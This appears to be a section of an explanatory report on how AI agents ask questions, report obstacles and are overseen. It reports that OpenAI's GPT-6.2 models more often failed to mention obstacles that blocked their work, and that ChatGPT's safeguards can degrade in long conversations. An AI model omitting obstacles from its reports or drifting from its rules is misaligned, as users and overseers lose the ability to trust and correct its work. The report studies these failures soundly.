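An agent may also run into a problem partway through a job, such as a missing file. It can ask for help, work around the problem and report it, or say nothing. If it says nothing, the user has little chance of correcting the result, so the argument for giving provisional answers no longer applies.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could evidently report the obstacles but didn't do so reliably by default. The omissions also fall short of OpenAI's own rules. The new Model Spec says that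 models should make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests for two opposite errors when something breaks during a repair. An agent may keep trying after the evidence shows that it can't fix the problem, or it may hand the job back while a repair is still possible. Each agent works with and without a tool for escalating to a person, which helps to show whether it persists only because it has no clear way to hand the job over.

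### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

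That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated from its own tests that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. The estimate doesn't show which stage of training caused the original weakness. That weakness also differs from the multi-turn gap, because it is a failure to keep following a rule that the model applied at the start.

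### Do newer models ask more?

No published study seems to have counted questions in the same product across several generations of models. In *HiL-Bench*, GPT-5.4 asked about slightly more of the gaps than GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-6 Astra's score on the current leaderboard is higher than any of GPT-5.4's results when it could ask questions, whether for tasks solved, gaps asked about or relevant questions. This suggests better judgement about asking, but not necessarily more questions.

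Meanwhile, people are letting agents work alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that Claude needed less help, or that staff checked it less.

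Training can improve how agents ask. Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to ask about real gaps and avoid needless questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between database and software work. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but it hasn't published a comparison with a version without this training. How often Claude Code asks questions therefore reflects an unknown mix of the model's training, the product's features and the way people use it.
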